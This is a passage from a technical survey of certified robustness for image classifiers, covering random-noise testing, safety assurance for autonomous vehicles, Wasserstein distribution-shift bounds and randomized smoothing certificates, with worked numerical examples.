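One can also sample the perturbations, by adding random noise to each image and counting how often the label changes. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* gives guarantees of this kind over the whole input domain, for a random input with a random perturbation. These guarantees suit a camera whose sensor adds noise, but they can be badly misleading against an adversary, because in a space with many dimensions almost all random directions miss the one that would change the label.

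Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, works out how rare such hits are. Let the boundary between two labels be flat and at Euclidean distance $a$ from an input with $d$ values. An adversary who moves straight towards the boundary has to travel just over $a$. A random perturbation of length $r\ge a$ crosses the boundary with probability at most

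$$e^{-a^2d/(2r^2)} .$$

This is because a random perturbation of length $r$ spreads over all $d$ directions, so it typically moves the input only about $r/\sqrt d$ towards the boundary, or $r/55$ for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values.

For the ResNet-56 mentioned at the start, a perturbation of length about 0.07 was enough to remove the margin at one CIFAR-10 image. If the decision boundary there were flat, a random perturbation five times as long would cross it with probability below $10^{-26}$. One could then test a billion such noisy copies of the image without seeing an error, although an adversary could cause one with a perturbation a fifth as long.

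The conclusion also holds for real boundaries, which are not flat. For a network with one layer of $n$ threshold units, Kůrková multiplies the bound by $n$ and takes $a$ as the distance to the nearest of the units' boundaries. For deep networks with the common ReLU units, she reports bounds that also improve quickly with the number of input values and worsen only mildly with the number of units. These results fit Szegedy and colleagues' conjecture that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable yet lie close to almost every test image.

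Random sampling is therefore a sound way to choose inputs but not perturbations. When no adversary selects the photographs, they arrive by chance, so a random sample represents them fairly. The adversary does choose the perturbation, so evaluating robustness requires a search for the worst one or a proof that covers all of them.

### From stable points to a safety claim

Even a sound bound on unstable inputs may not be evidence of safety. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) examined what evidence could support an assurance case, a structured argument that a self-driving vehicle is safe enough to deploy. They concluded that checks at individual points support no claim in such an argument.

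Part of their objection is that nobody can list all future inputs to check them. But developers can put an upper bound on how often failures occur by checking a random sample instead, as long as they can draw it from the conditions of actual use.

Their other arguments are harder to answer. The usual measures of distance between images match human perception poorly, so of two images equally far from an original, one can look almost unchanged and the other clearly altered. The size of the neighbourhood is therefore arbitrary. The checks also assume an unusual attacker, who receives an image and must change it without anyone noticing. Someone who wants a vehicle to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. If the system's failures on the road are not caused by small pixel changes, even a million stable images would not show that it is safe.

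Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some vision systems cannot be verified against the properties that matter for vehicles. They recommend writing new specifications tied to safety and adding separate safety monitors so that less depends on any one learned component.

Work on reliability offers a possible reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells and estimate two things for each: how often inputs in use will fall into the cell, and how well the classifier keeps the correct label within it. The probabilities of the cells form the "operational profile". Combining them gives an estimate of the probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level:

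$$\text{misclassification probability}\approx\sum_{\text{cells}}\Pr[\text{input falls in the cell}]\times\text{share of the cell misclassified}.$$

Suppose the cells are much larger than theirs, one for each type of weather. A vehicle takes 90% of its pictures in clear weather and misclassifies 0.01% of them, takes 9% in rain and misclassifies 0.1% of those, and takes 1% in fog and misclassifies 5% of those. The overall error rate is 0.068%, and fog accounts for almost three quarters of it. Many more checks in clear weather would barely improve the estimate of that rate.

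A probability of this kind can directly support a safety claim. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) expresses reliability as the probability that a system fails dangerously each time it has to act, and derives the required figure from the design of the whole system, including any backup. If a classifier and its backup each independently fail once in 1,000 times, they fail together once in a million times. But if fog causes both to fail, they may fail together almost once in 1,000 times, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues warn against assuming independence.

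The reply is still far from complete. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated a prototype on simplified case studies, and small cells are impractical for raw images. Splitting each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into just two ranges would create more than $10^{924}$ cells, so almost every cell would be empty in any dataset. Developers would need a description of the input with far fewer dimensions, and would have to show that it captures what makes an image difficult. Checks within small neighbourhoods would still miss the covered stop sign, unless the profile included covered signs.

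The estimate also applies only to the conditions for which it was made. If the vehicle moves to a coast where fog accounts for 10% of its pictures and clear weather for 81%, its misclassification probability rises from 0.068% to 0.52%, even though the classifier and its error rate in each kind of weather have not changed.

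## A dataset that shifts as a whole

The vehicle that moves to a foggy coast makes more errors because its population of pictures has changed, although nobody has altered any particular picture. A guarantee against such changes has to include a limit on how far the population may move. The limit can apply to the distance each input moves, or only to the average distance, which lets some inputs move a long way if others don't move. An adversary limited only on average can concentrate its changes on the weakest inputs, and so may do far more damage than one held to the same distance on every input.

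### Two distances between populations

Let $P$ be the original population and $Q$ the shifted one. A transport plan $\pi$ describes how to turn $P$ into $Q$ by moving probability from place to place, much as one might plan how to reshape a heap of sand. It pairs each original input $x$ with a new input $x'$, or divides the probability of $x$ among several new inputs. The Wasserstein distances describe the best possible plan:

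$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[d(x,x')],\qquad W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_\pi\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}_\pi\, d(x,x').$$

$W_1$ is the smallest achievable average distance, and $W_\infty$ is the smallest achievable maximum distance, ignoring moves of probability zero. Each input keeps its label when it moves, so a picture of a cat still counts as a cat. If one of ten equally likely photographs, all far apart, moves by a distance of 1 and the others don't move, $W_1$ is 0.1 and $W_\infty$ is 1.

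On the coast, the share of foggy pictures rises from 1% to 10% and the share of clear ones falls from 90% to 81%. Changing nine pictures in every hundred from clear to foggy produces this shift, so $W_1$ is at most 0.09 times the distance between a clear picture and a foggy one. $W_\infty$ is at least the distance from a clear picture to the nearest rainy or foggy one, however few pictures change.

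Robust accuracy corresponds to $W_\infty$. If $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$, some plan moves essentially no input farther than $\varepsilon$. An input that is correct and stable at that budget stays correct wherever the plan sends it, so accuracy on $Q$ is at least the robust accuracy on $P$. An adversary can force accuracy down to this value by moving every unstable input to a wrongly labelled one nearby. Therefore

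$$\min_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \text{accuracy}(f,Q)=\mathrm{RA}(f,\varepsilon).$$

*Concave Certificates* proves this for a finite sample and any loss, with a tiny amount added to the budget on one side because a best plan may not exist. Robust accuracy on a population is therefore also a guarantee about shifted populations, provided that no input moves farther than the budget.

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so $W_1(P,Q)\le W_\infty(P,Q)$. Every population within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ under $W_\infty$ is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ under $W_1$, but the reverse is false. An adversary with a $W_1$ budget of $\varepsilon$ has more populations to choose from than one with the same $W_\infty$ budget, and can do at least as much damage.

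### Attacking the cheapest points first

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 points correctly and all of them lie 0.5 from the decision boundary. If an adversary can move each point by at most 0.4, none can cross, and accuracy stays at 100%. Now suppose the adversary can instead move the points by 0.1 on average, for a total distance of 100. Moving one point just over the boundary takes about 0.5, so the adversary can push about 200 across and leave the other 800 in place. Accuracy falls to about 80%, although the average limit is only a quarter of the per-point limit that did no harm.

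Between these two adversaries lies $W_2$, which limits the square root of the average squared distance and so makes long moves more expensive. With a $W_2$ budget of 0.1, the average squared distance may be 0.01. A crossing costs 0.25, so about 4% of the points can cross. For the same 1,000 points, the largest possible errors are:

| Budget | $W_\infty$ (every point) | $W_2$ | $W_1$ (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
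| 0.1 | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 64% | 80% |

Uneven radii help the adversary further. If 500 points lie at 0.1 from the boundary and 500 at 0.9, an average budget of 0.05 per point gives a total of 50, enough to push all 500 closer points across and raise the error to about 50%. If every point lies at 0.5, the mean radius is the same, but the same budget causes an error of only 10%.

The adversary does best by attacking points in increasing order of stability radius, because each crossing adds one error, whichever point it is. If it attacked a point with radius 0.9 and spared one with radius 0.1, it could swap them, cause the same number of errors and have 0.8 left over. Points that the classifier already gets wrong use none of the budget and come first. When the remaining budget is too small for the whole of the next point, the adversary can use it on part of that point, because a plan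 can divide a point's probability.

For a population with smoothly varying radii, this means attacking every input with a radius up to some threshold $t$, which satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[\,r\cdot\mathbf 1[r\le t]\,\big]=\varepsilon .$$

Here $r$ is the stability radius, or zero for a misclassified input. The remaining accuracy is $\mathrm{RA}(f,t)$, the robust accuracy at budget $t$ instead of $\varepsilon$. So the full robustness curve determines the damage from an average budget, but robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ alone does not.

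Certificates at individual points can therefore support a claim about a shifted population, as long as one reads them at a larger radius. Suppose certified accuracy at radius $r$ is $\mathrm{CA}(f,r)$. To change one of the certified answers, the adversary has to move that input by more than $r$, and with an average budget of $\varepsilon$ it can do this to at most a share $\varepsilon/r$ of the population. Hence

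$$\text{accuracy}(f,Q)\ \ge\ \mathrm{CA}(f,r)-\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\qquad\text{whenever } W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon .$$

If a model answers correctly with a certificate of radius 0.5 on 60% of the population, its accuracy stays at 40% or more under any shift with an average distance of 0.1. The bound holds for each value of $r$, so one can try several and keep the highest bound. When $P$ is a population rather than a fixed sample, the estimate of $\mathrm{CA}$ also needs a margin for sampling error.

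### Lipschitz bounds and a price on movement

The distributionally robust risk is the largest expected loss over all populations within a given Wasserstein distance. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, moving the inputs by $\varepsilon$ on average raises the expected loss by at most $L\varepsilon$, however unevenly the adversary distributes the movement among them. *Concave Certificates* notes that this bound is exact for linear models.

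The error rate has no such constant because the error on a single point jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. A common solution is to use a continuous loss that is never smaller than the error, such as one that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the classifier's margin shrinks to zero. The slope of this loss depends on the network's own Lipschitz constant, and the available values for deep networks are often so large that the bound is useless.

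In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi avoid a global constant by putting a price on movement. The adversary may move any input as far as it likes but pays $\gamma$ for each unit of cost. At an original example $z_0$, its best profit is

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\ \big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $c$ the cost of moving from $z_0$ to $z$. The worst expected loss with a total budget of $\rho$ is then

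$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_P[\phi_\gamma]\big\},$$

where $W_c$ is the average cost of the cheapest plan. One direction is easy to check. By the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, the loss at any new position is at most $\phi_\gamma(z_0)+\gamma c(z,z_0)$. Averaging over a plan within the budget gives $\mathbb E_P[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\rho$, so the right-hand side is an upper limit at every price. The theorem adds that the best price makes the limit exact. It replaces a search over all possible populations with a separate search around each individual point, plus a single number that links them.

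In the earlier example, the adversary gains 1 from each error, minus a penalty of $\gamma$ times the ordinary distance $r$ it must move the point. Its net gain at each point is therefore $\max(1-\gamma r,\,0)$. Half the points have $r=0.1$ and half have $r=0.9$, so no attack has a positive net gain when $\gamma=10$. The limit on the error rate is then $10\times0.05=50\%$, the same as the result of attacking the points with the smallest $r$ first.

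Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$, the strength of the penalty for perturbing the data. For each training example $z_0$, their algorithm takes small steps to increase the penalized loss, $\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$, then updates the weights to reduce the loss at the point it reaches. This resembles ordinary adversarial training, but the search has a guarantee that PGD lacks. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalized loss has a single peak, so the search finds the true worst case. The smoothness condition excludes networks with ReLU units, whose slopes change abruptly, so the researchers used ELU, a smooth alternative. The guarantee also covers only small perturbations, because a large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small allowed shift in the dataset.

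Their certificate for the population adds a statistical term $\epsilon_n$ to the value on $n$ training examples:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(z_i)+\epsilon_n .$$

With high probability, this bound holds for all weights and all values of $\rho$ and $\gamma$ at once, so it remains valid for a network trained on the same examples. Because it covers all weights, $\epsilon_n$ grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it from their graphs of the certificate. The term is unnecessary for a fixed test set, and $\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum\phi_\gamma(z_i)$ also bounds the average loss when each test example may move separately at a transport cost of up to $\rho$.

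The experiments used squared Euclidean distance as the transport cost, so $\sqrt\rho$ is a $W_2$ distance and the budgets are not comparable with $W_1$ budgets. In one test, the inputs were points in a plane, with one class inside a circle and the other outside it. About 70% of the points were in the inner class, and the method pushed the decision boundary outwards, away from them. This is sensible when the budget is an average over the dataset, but it leaves the smaller class closer to the boundary.

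On MNIST, every training method they compared reached at least 99% accuracy without an attack, and theirs made the fewest errors under small Euclidean and $L_\infty$ attacks. With the penalty on perturbations used for training, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images, so the search might miss the worst case for the other 2%. When they halved the penalty to train against larger perturbations, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images. Against large attacks, especially in $L_\infty$, their network did worse than networks given ordinary adversarial training for $L_\infty$ attacks.

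### Accuracy with a noisy input

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for any network by adding random noise to each input before classifying it. Ordinary randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, but this method classifies only one. The guarantee covers the average accuracy of this randomized classifier and does not certify any particular answer.

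For a given input $x$ with label $y$, let $\bar h(x,y)$ be the probability that the noisy copy gets the right label. If $x$ moves to $x'$, the two clouds of noisy copies still overlap. The probability of a correct answer can change by at most the total variation distance between the clouds. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value, this distance is

$$\psi(t)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{t}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

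where $t$ is the Euclidean distance between $x$ and $x'$, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. The same limit applies to every network, because it depends only on the noise.

The function $\psi$ is concave, meaning that its graph gets flatter as $t$ grows. For such a function, the average of $\psi(t)$ is never more than $\psi$ of the average distance (Jensen's inequality). So if $W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$,

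$$\big|\,\mathbb E_P[\bar h]-\mathbb E_Q[\bar h]\,\big|\ \le\ \mathbb E_\pi\big[\psi(d(x,x'))\big]\ \le\ \psi(\varepsilon).$$

An average shift of a tenth of $\sigma$ can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a shift of half of $\sigma$ by at most about 20. The limit is the same whether the adversary moves every input by $\varepsilon$ or moves some further than others with the same average. Without noise, an adversary does more damage by concentrating the shift on some inputs, because the model's answer stays the same until an input reaches the decision boundary and then flips at once. Noise replaces this jump with a gradual decline, but strong noise also lowers accuracy on the original images.

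Kumar and colleagues tested an attack on CIFAR-10 that limits the average perturbation size over the dataset. For each image, they computed a small perturbation that would fool an ordinary network and applied it only if its length was below a threshold. This amounts to attacking the images that need the smallest perturbations first, except that the computed perturbation may be larger than necessary. The ordinary network's accuracy fell far below the level guaranteed for the networks with noise.

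A perturbation raises the noisy classifier's probability of error, rather than simply succeeding or failing. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried 16 perturbation sizes per image, compared the increase in error probability per unit of distance, and attacked only where this ratio was high enough.

The method can also measure distance by how much a transformation changes an image. In the colour shift, three numbers $(\theta_R,\theta_G,\theta_B)$ multiply the red, green and blue values by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, and the program then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest vector $\theta$ that turns one into the other. Because of the rescaling, adding the same number to all three entries of $\theta$ changes nothing, so the shortest vector that doubles red relative to the other colours is $(2/3,-1/3,-1/3)$.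 Its length is only about 0.82, even though the shift can change thousands of pixel values by a large amount. The noise is a random colour shift. With $\sigma=10$, one of the values tested, colour shifts with an average size of 1 lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

For some transformations, the accuracy need not fall. A hue shift rotates every colour around the colour wheel. If the classifier first rotates the hue by a random angle from the whole circle, an image and its hue-shifted version produce exactly the same distribution of noisy copies, so $\psi$ is zero. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, this gave a certified accuracy of 87.9% under any hue shift. Keeping only one randomly chosen colour channel and rescaling it gave 87.1% under any colour shift. Both methods discard colour information that could have helped the classifier.

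Computing these certificates took about 25 seconds for 100,000 noisy samples, with a stated confidence of 99.9%. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so some must have been reused with fresh noise. As with Blohm and colleagues' noisy copies, the stated confidence therefore strictly applies to those images, not to the population.

### Bounds from the growth of the loss

*Concave Certificates* applies a similar argument to the loss itself, without adding noise. For each of $n$ sample points, define the growth of the loss as

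$$\Delta_i(t)=\sup\{\ell(z')-\ell(z_i): d(z',z_i)\le t\},$$

the largest increase that an adversary can cause by moving that point up to a distance $t$. For a $W_1$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the paper proves that the largest increase in the average loss lies between two values:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{t\ge\varepsilon}\ \frac{\varepsilon}{t}\,\Delta_i(t)\ \ \le\ \ \text{largest increase}\ \ \le\ \ C(\varepsilon).$$

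The lower bound comes from an adversary that gives every point an equal share of the budget but can move a fraction $\varepsilon/t$ of the point's probability by the longer distance $t$. The upper bound uses the lowest concave curve $C$ that is nowhere below the largest growth in loss, $\max_i\Delta_i(t)$. No point's loss can grow by more than $C(t)$ at distance $t$, and because $C$ is concave, Jensen's inequality again makes the bound hold however the adversary uses the budget.

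When all the points lie 0.5 from the boundary and the loss is 1 for an error, both bounds equal $\varepsilon/0.5$ for budgets up to 0.5, so they give exactly 20% at a budget of 0.1. When half the points lie at 0.1 and half at 0.9, the bounds can differ:

| Average budget | Lower bound | Largest possible error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% |

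The upper bound is too high at a budget of 0.1 because it treats every point as if it were as fragile as the weakest. In an extreme case, 999 points have a radius of 0.5 and one has a radius of 0.001. An average budget of 0.001 can then cause an error of only about 0.3%, but the upper bound is 100%. For error rates, a calculation that uses every point's radius is much more informative.

The concave bound is more useful for losses with no Lipschitz constant, such as one that grows with the square root of the prediction error and is infinitely steep at zero. The paper also identifies when no finite bound exists. Under a $W_1$ budget, an adversary can move a fraction $\varepsilon/t$ of the probability by a distance $t$. If the loss grows like $t^2$, as squared error does in a linear model, the average rises by about $\varepsilon t$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases. Under $W_2$ the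 increase is finite, because long moves use more of the budget. Error rates are always bounded, since an error counts as 1 however far the input moves.

Exact growth curves are hard to compute for neural networks, so the paper introduces an "adversarial score", a looser concave bound built up layer by layer. It tests the score on a network that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 places. The score stayed below the Lipschitz bound throughout training and fluctuated less than an estimate based on the average steepness of the loss at the data points. That estimate is accurate only for very small budgets and can be too low, so it is not a certificate.

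This is a single regression task with two inputs and a tiny network, so it provides little evidence about image classifiers. The score relies on the network's tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. For linear layers and ReLU units, the score equals the Lipschitz bound, so it would be no improvement for an ordinary ReLU network.

### Do real shifts fit inside a Wasserstein ball?

All of these guarantees cover a Wasserstein ball, the set of populations within a stated distance of the original, and real changes may lie outside it. Kumar and colleagues treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so no population within a finite distance can have different class proportions. If cats rise from 10% to 12% of the pictures, the guarantee no longer applies, even if every picture looks like those in the original population. *Concave Certificates* allows a finite distance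 between labels, so the ball can include such shifts, but someone has to choose that distance.

Measuring changes by pixel distance is another weak point. Fog changes most of the pixels in a picture, so a ball large enough to contain foggy pictures also contains many other alterations, including some that would make the picture unrecognisable. The guaranteed accuracy may then be close to zero, even if the classifier copes fairly well with fog.

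Kumar and colleagues reply by measuring distance in terms of the transformation, as they do for colour and hue. This works well for changes that someone can describe in advance with a few numbers. But if no transformation of the chosen kind turns one image into another, the two are infinitely far apart, so the 87.9% for hue shifts does not cover a camera that also blurs the image slightly. The researchers concede that preset distances may not suit more complex shifts, and leave weather patterns and facial expressions to future work.

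Training against a Wasserstein ball might still help with shifts outside it. Sinha and colleagues trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart while an adversary perturbed the simulated motion. They then changed the physics and compared this robust program with an ordinary one in trials of up to 400 steps. With a pole twice as heavy, the ordinary program lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. With gravity five times as strong, they averaged 190 and 399. These results are encouraging, but the control task is simple, the comparison includes only one ordinary program, and no certificate covers the changed physics.

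Even if the distance is appropriate, developers have to decide how large a shift to allow for. Estimating $W_1$ from samples is very hard when each input has many values. *Concave Certificates* gives the typical distance between a sample and its own population as roughly proportional to $N^{-1/n}$, for $N$ inputs with $n$ values each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each, this factor is 0.996, so the sample is hardly closer to the population than a single image would be. The distance can shrink faster as $N$ grows if real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. Kumar and colleagues avoid part of the problem by centring their ball on the population and estimating only the average accuracy there, but they still need to know how far the population will move.

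If developers can collect pictures from the coast before they deploy the vehicle, they can label 1,000 randomly chosen ones and measure the accuracy directly, without using this distance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true accuracy on the coast is then at most 3.9 points below the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. A Wasserstein guarantee is more useful when the new conditions are unknown or an adversary will choose them.

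## Randomized smoothing and guarantees issued one input at a time

Kumar and colleagues' guarantee is about average accuracy, whereas ordinary randomized smoothing certifies each input separately. To conclude from these certificates that every certified answer in a dataset is stable, we need to know that they are all true at once and that they all describe the same classifier. Certifying inputs one at a time does not ensure either condition.

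### How a vote becomes a certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It starts with any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and a noise level $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

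The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and is drawn independently for every pixel value. The certificates apply to $g$, and $f$ may still be as fragile as before.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates them:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the image and notes the most common label, say "cat".
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how many are labelled "cat".
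3. From the count it computes a lower limit $\underline p$ on the probability of "cat". The chance that this limit is above the true probability is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
4. If $\underline p$ is above one half, it returns "cat" with the certified Euclidean radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise it abstains.

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If $\sigma=0.25$ and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", the lower limit is about 0.989, $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29, and the certified radius is about 0.57.

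The formula comes from asking how far the probability of "cat" can fall when an adversary moves the image by a distance $t$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. If noisy copies of the original image land on the "cat" side with probability $p$, the boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away. Moving the image by $t$ brings it that much closer, and the probability becomes

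$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{t}{\sigma}\right).$$

This probability stays above one half as long as $t<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. No larger ball can be certified without further information about $f$, because $f$ might be that worst classifier. For other base classifiers, the true stability radius of $g$ can be much larger than the certified radius.

The method works with networks of any size and design. It can also add noise to data other than pixels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the idea to the labels of the training set. The main drawback is computing time. In 2019, one certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

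In everyday use, a system would take a vote over fewer noisy copies, and it may then abstain. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that the program abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary can cause more abstentions by moving an image, within its certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate still holds there, because a vote over infinitely many copies would favour "cat", but the system gives no answer.

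### Ten false certificates in ten thousand

Each certificate is false with probability at most $\alpha$, because the classifier may by chance label an unusually large share of the 100,000 noisy copies as cats. With $\alpha=0.001$ and certificates for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the expected number of false ones is at most ten.

Ten images in 10,000 barely change an average. Let $\hat a$ be the measured share of $n$ test images with a correct label and a certificate for the chosen budget. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\rho$, the share that is truly correct and stable is at least

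$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\hat a-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{n}}-\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3n}\right).$$

If $\hat a$ is 60%, $n$ is 10,000, and $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both 0.001, the limit is 59.8%. For the 500 ImageNet images they certified, the correction is about one percentage point. They considered this negligible and reported the uncorrected figures.

The method gives much less assurance that all 10,000 certificates are true. If each were false with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the chance that none was false would be $0.999^{10000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The actual chance may be higher, since many true radii exceed their certified radii, but the method does not guarantee this. The difference matters if a hospital promises each patient that the classification of their scan is stable, or if an adversary can search the certified inputs for one whose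 certificate is false.

We can repair the claim by giving each of the $n$ certificates an error probability of $\alpha/n$. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{at least one is false}]\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^n \Pr[\text{certificate } i \text{ is false}]\ \le\ n\cdot\frac{\alpha}{n}=\alpha .$$

This is the union bound, and it holds even if the errors are related, for instance because the program reused the same noise for every image. For 10,000 images and $\alpha=0.001$, each certificate needs an error probability of one in ten million.

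The cost in radius is small. If all $m$ noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit on its probability is $\alpha^{1/m}$, because a smaller probability would produce such a unanimous vote less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. The largest radius the program can ever certify is therefore $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/m})$. With 100,000 noisy copies, the correction changes the radius as follows:

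| Copies with the winning label | Radius at $\alpha=0.001$ | Radius at $\alpha=0.0000001$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.81\sigma$ | $3.60\sigma$ | 5.6% |
| 99% | $2.29\sigma$ | $2.27\sigma$ | 1.1% |
| 90% | $1.26\sigma$ | $1.25\sigma$ | 0.9% |

In the worst case, the unanimous vote, 233,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000 would restore the original radius.

A deployed system may not know how many certificates it will issue. It can give the $k$-th one an error probability of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, since these probabilities never add up to more than $\alpha$. With 100,000 noisy copies and $\alpha=0.001$, the ten-millionth certificate could still have a radius of up to $3.36\sigma$, only 12% below the uncorrected maximum.

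The correction makes the certificates jointly true for the inputs that received them. A claim about future inputs also needs the sampling argument for held-out data.

### Why researchers tune the noise to each input

The noise level involves a compromise. The radius is proportional to $\sigma$ for a given vote, but strong noise hides the object in the picture and makes the vote less reliable. Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four noise levels. The second column gives the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at $\alpha=0.001$, and the rest show certified accuracy at five budgets:

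| $\sigma$ | Largest radius | Budget 0 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 | Budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

No single noise level is best for every perturbation budget. An image far from any decision boundary could tolerate strong noise and get a large certified radius, while an image close to a boundary needs weak noise to be classified correctly.

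In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore chose $\sigma$ separately for each image. Their program adjusts $\sigma$ in small steps that increase the certified radius, then smooths the image with the final value. This raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% without retraining the networks.

### Two inputs, two classifiers

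Cohen's proof compares the votes at $x$ and at a nearby input $x'$ under the same noise. If the system uses a different noise level for $x'$, the certificate at $x$ doesn't cover the system's prediction at $x'$, so the ordinary certificate is unsound, as Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose inputs are numbers, and the base classifier outputs "dog" for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 and "cat" everywhere else. The system sets $\sigma=1$ for the input 0 and $\sigma=0.05$ for the input 1.

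At 0, about 95.2% of noisy copies are labelled "cat", so the certified radius is 1.66. The input 1 is within this radius, so its label should also be "cat". With $\sigma=1$ it would be, because only 8% of the noisy copies of 1 would fall in the "dog" interval. But the system uses $\sigma=0.05$ at 1, so about 95.4% of the copies fall in that interval, and the system labels 1 "dog" with a certified radius of 0.08.

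There is no statistical error in this example, since the probabilities are exact. Write $g_\sigma$ for the classifier smoothed with noise level $\sigma$. One certificate is true of $g_1$ and the other of $g_{0.05}$, but the system people actually use is

$$h(x)=g_{\sigma(x)}(x),$$

which agrees with $g_1$ at 0 and with $g_{0.05}$ at 1. A count of certified inputs is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if all the certificates concern one classifier. With tuned noise, the count adds up guarantees about many different classifiers, and it may exceed the robust accuracy of $h$. Reducing $\alpha$ does not help.

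### A repair that remembers earlier inputs

Alfarra and colleagues fix the problem by adding a memory. The system stores every input it has classified, with its label and certified region. If a new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, the system replaces the voted label with the stored one and confines the new region to the stored region. If the new input lies outside a stored region with a different label but their regions overlap, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer do. It leaves overlapping regions with the same label unchanged.

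This makes the certificates consistent, but the system's answers then depend on the order of the inputs. In the example, if 0 arrives first, the system stores "cat" for everything within 1.66 and has to answer "cat" at 1. If 1 arrives first, it answers "dog" and stores the region from about 0.92 to 1.08. When 0 arrives later, the system still answers "cat" but trims the radius to 0.92.

An adversary can exploit this by sending the perturbed image before the system has processed the original. Memory also makes it hard to classify many inputs in parallel, as Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) point out in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

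In their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping certified regions with different labels among the test images, so the memory did not change any reported radius. This is weak evidence that the uncorrected certificates were sound, because a false certificate would show up at a perturbed image close to one test image, and the test set does not contain such perturbed images.

### How slowly the noise may vary

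Another approach is to let $\sigma(x)$ vary from input to input and account for the variation in the certificate. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that this approach allows very little variation in $\sigma(x)$ for images.

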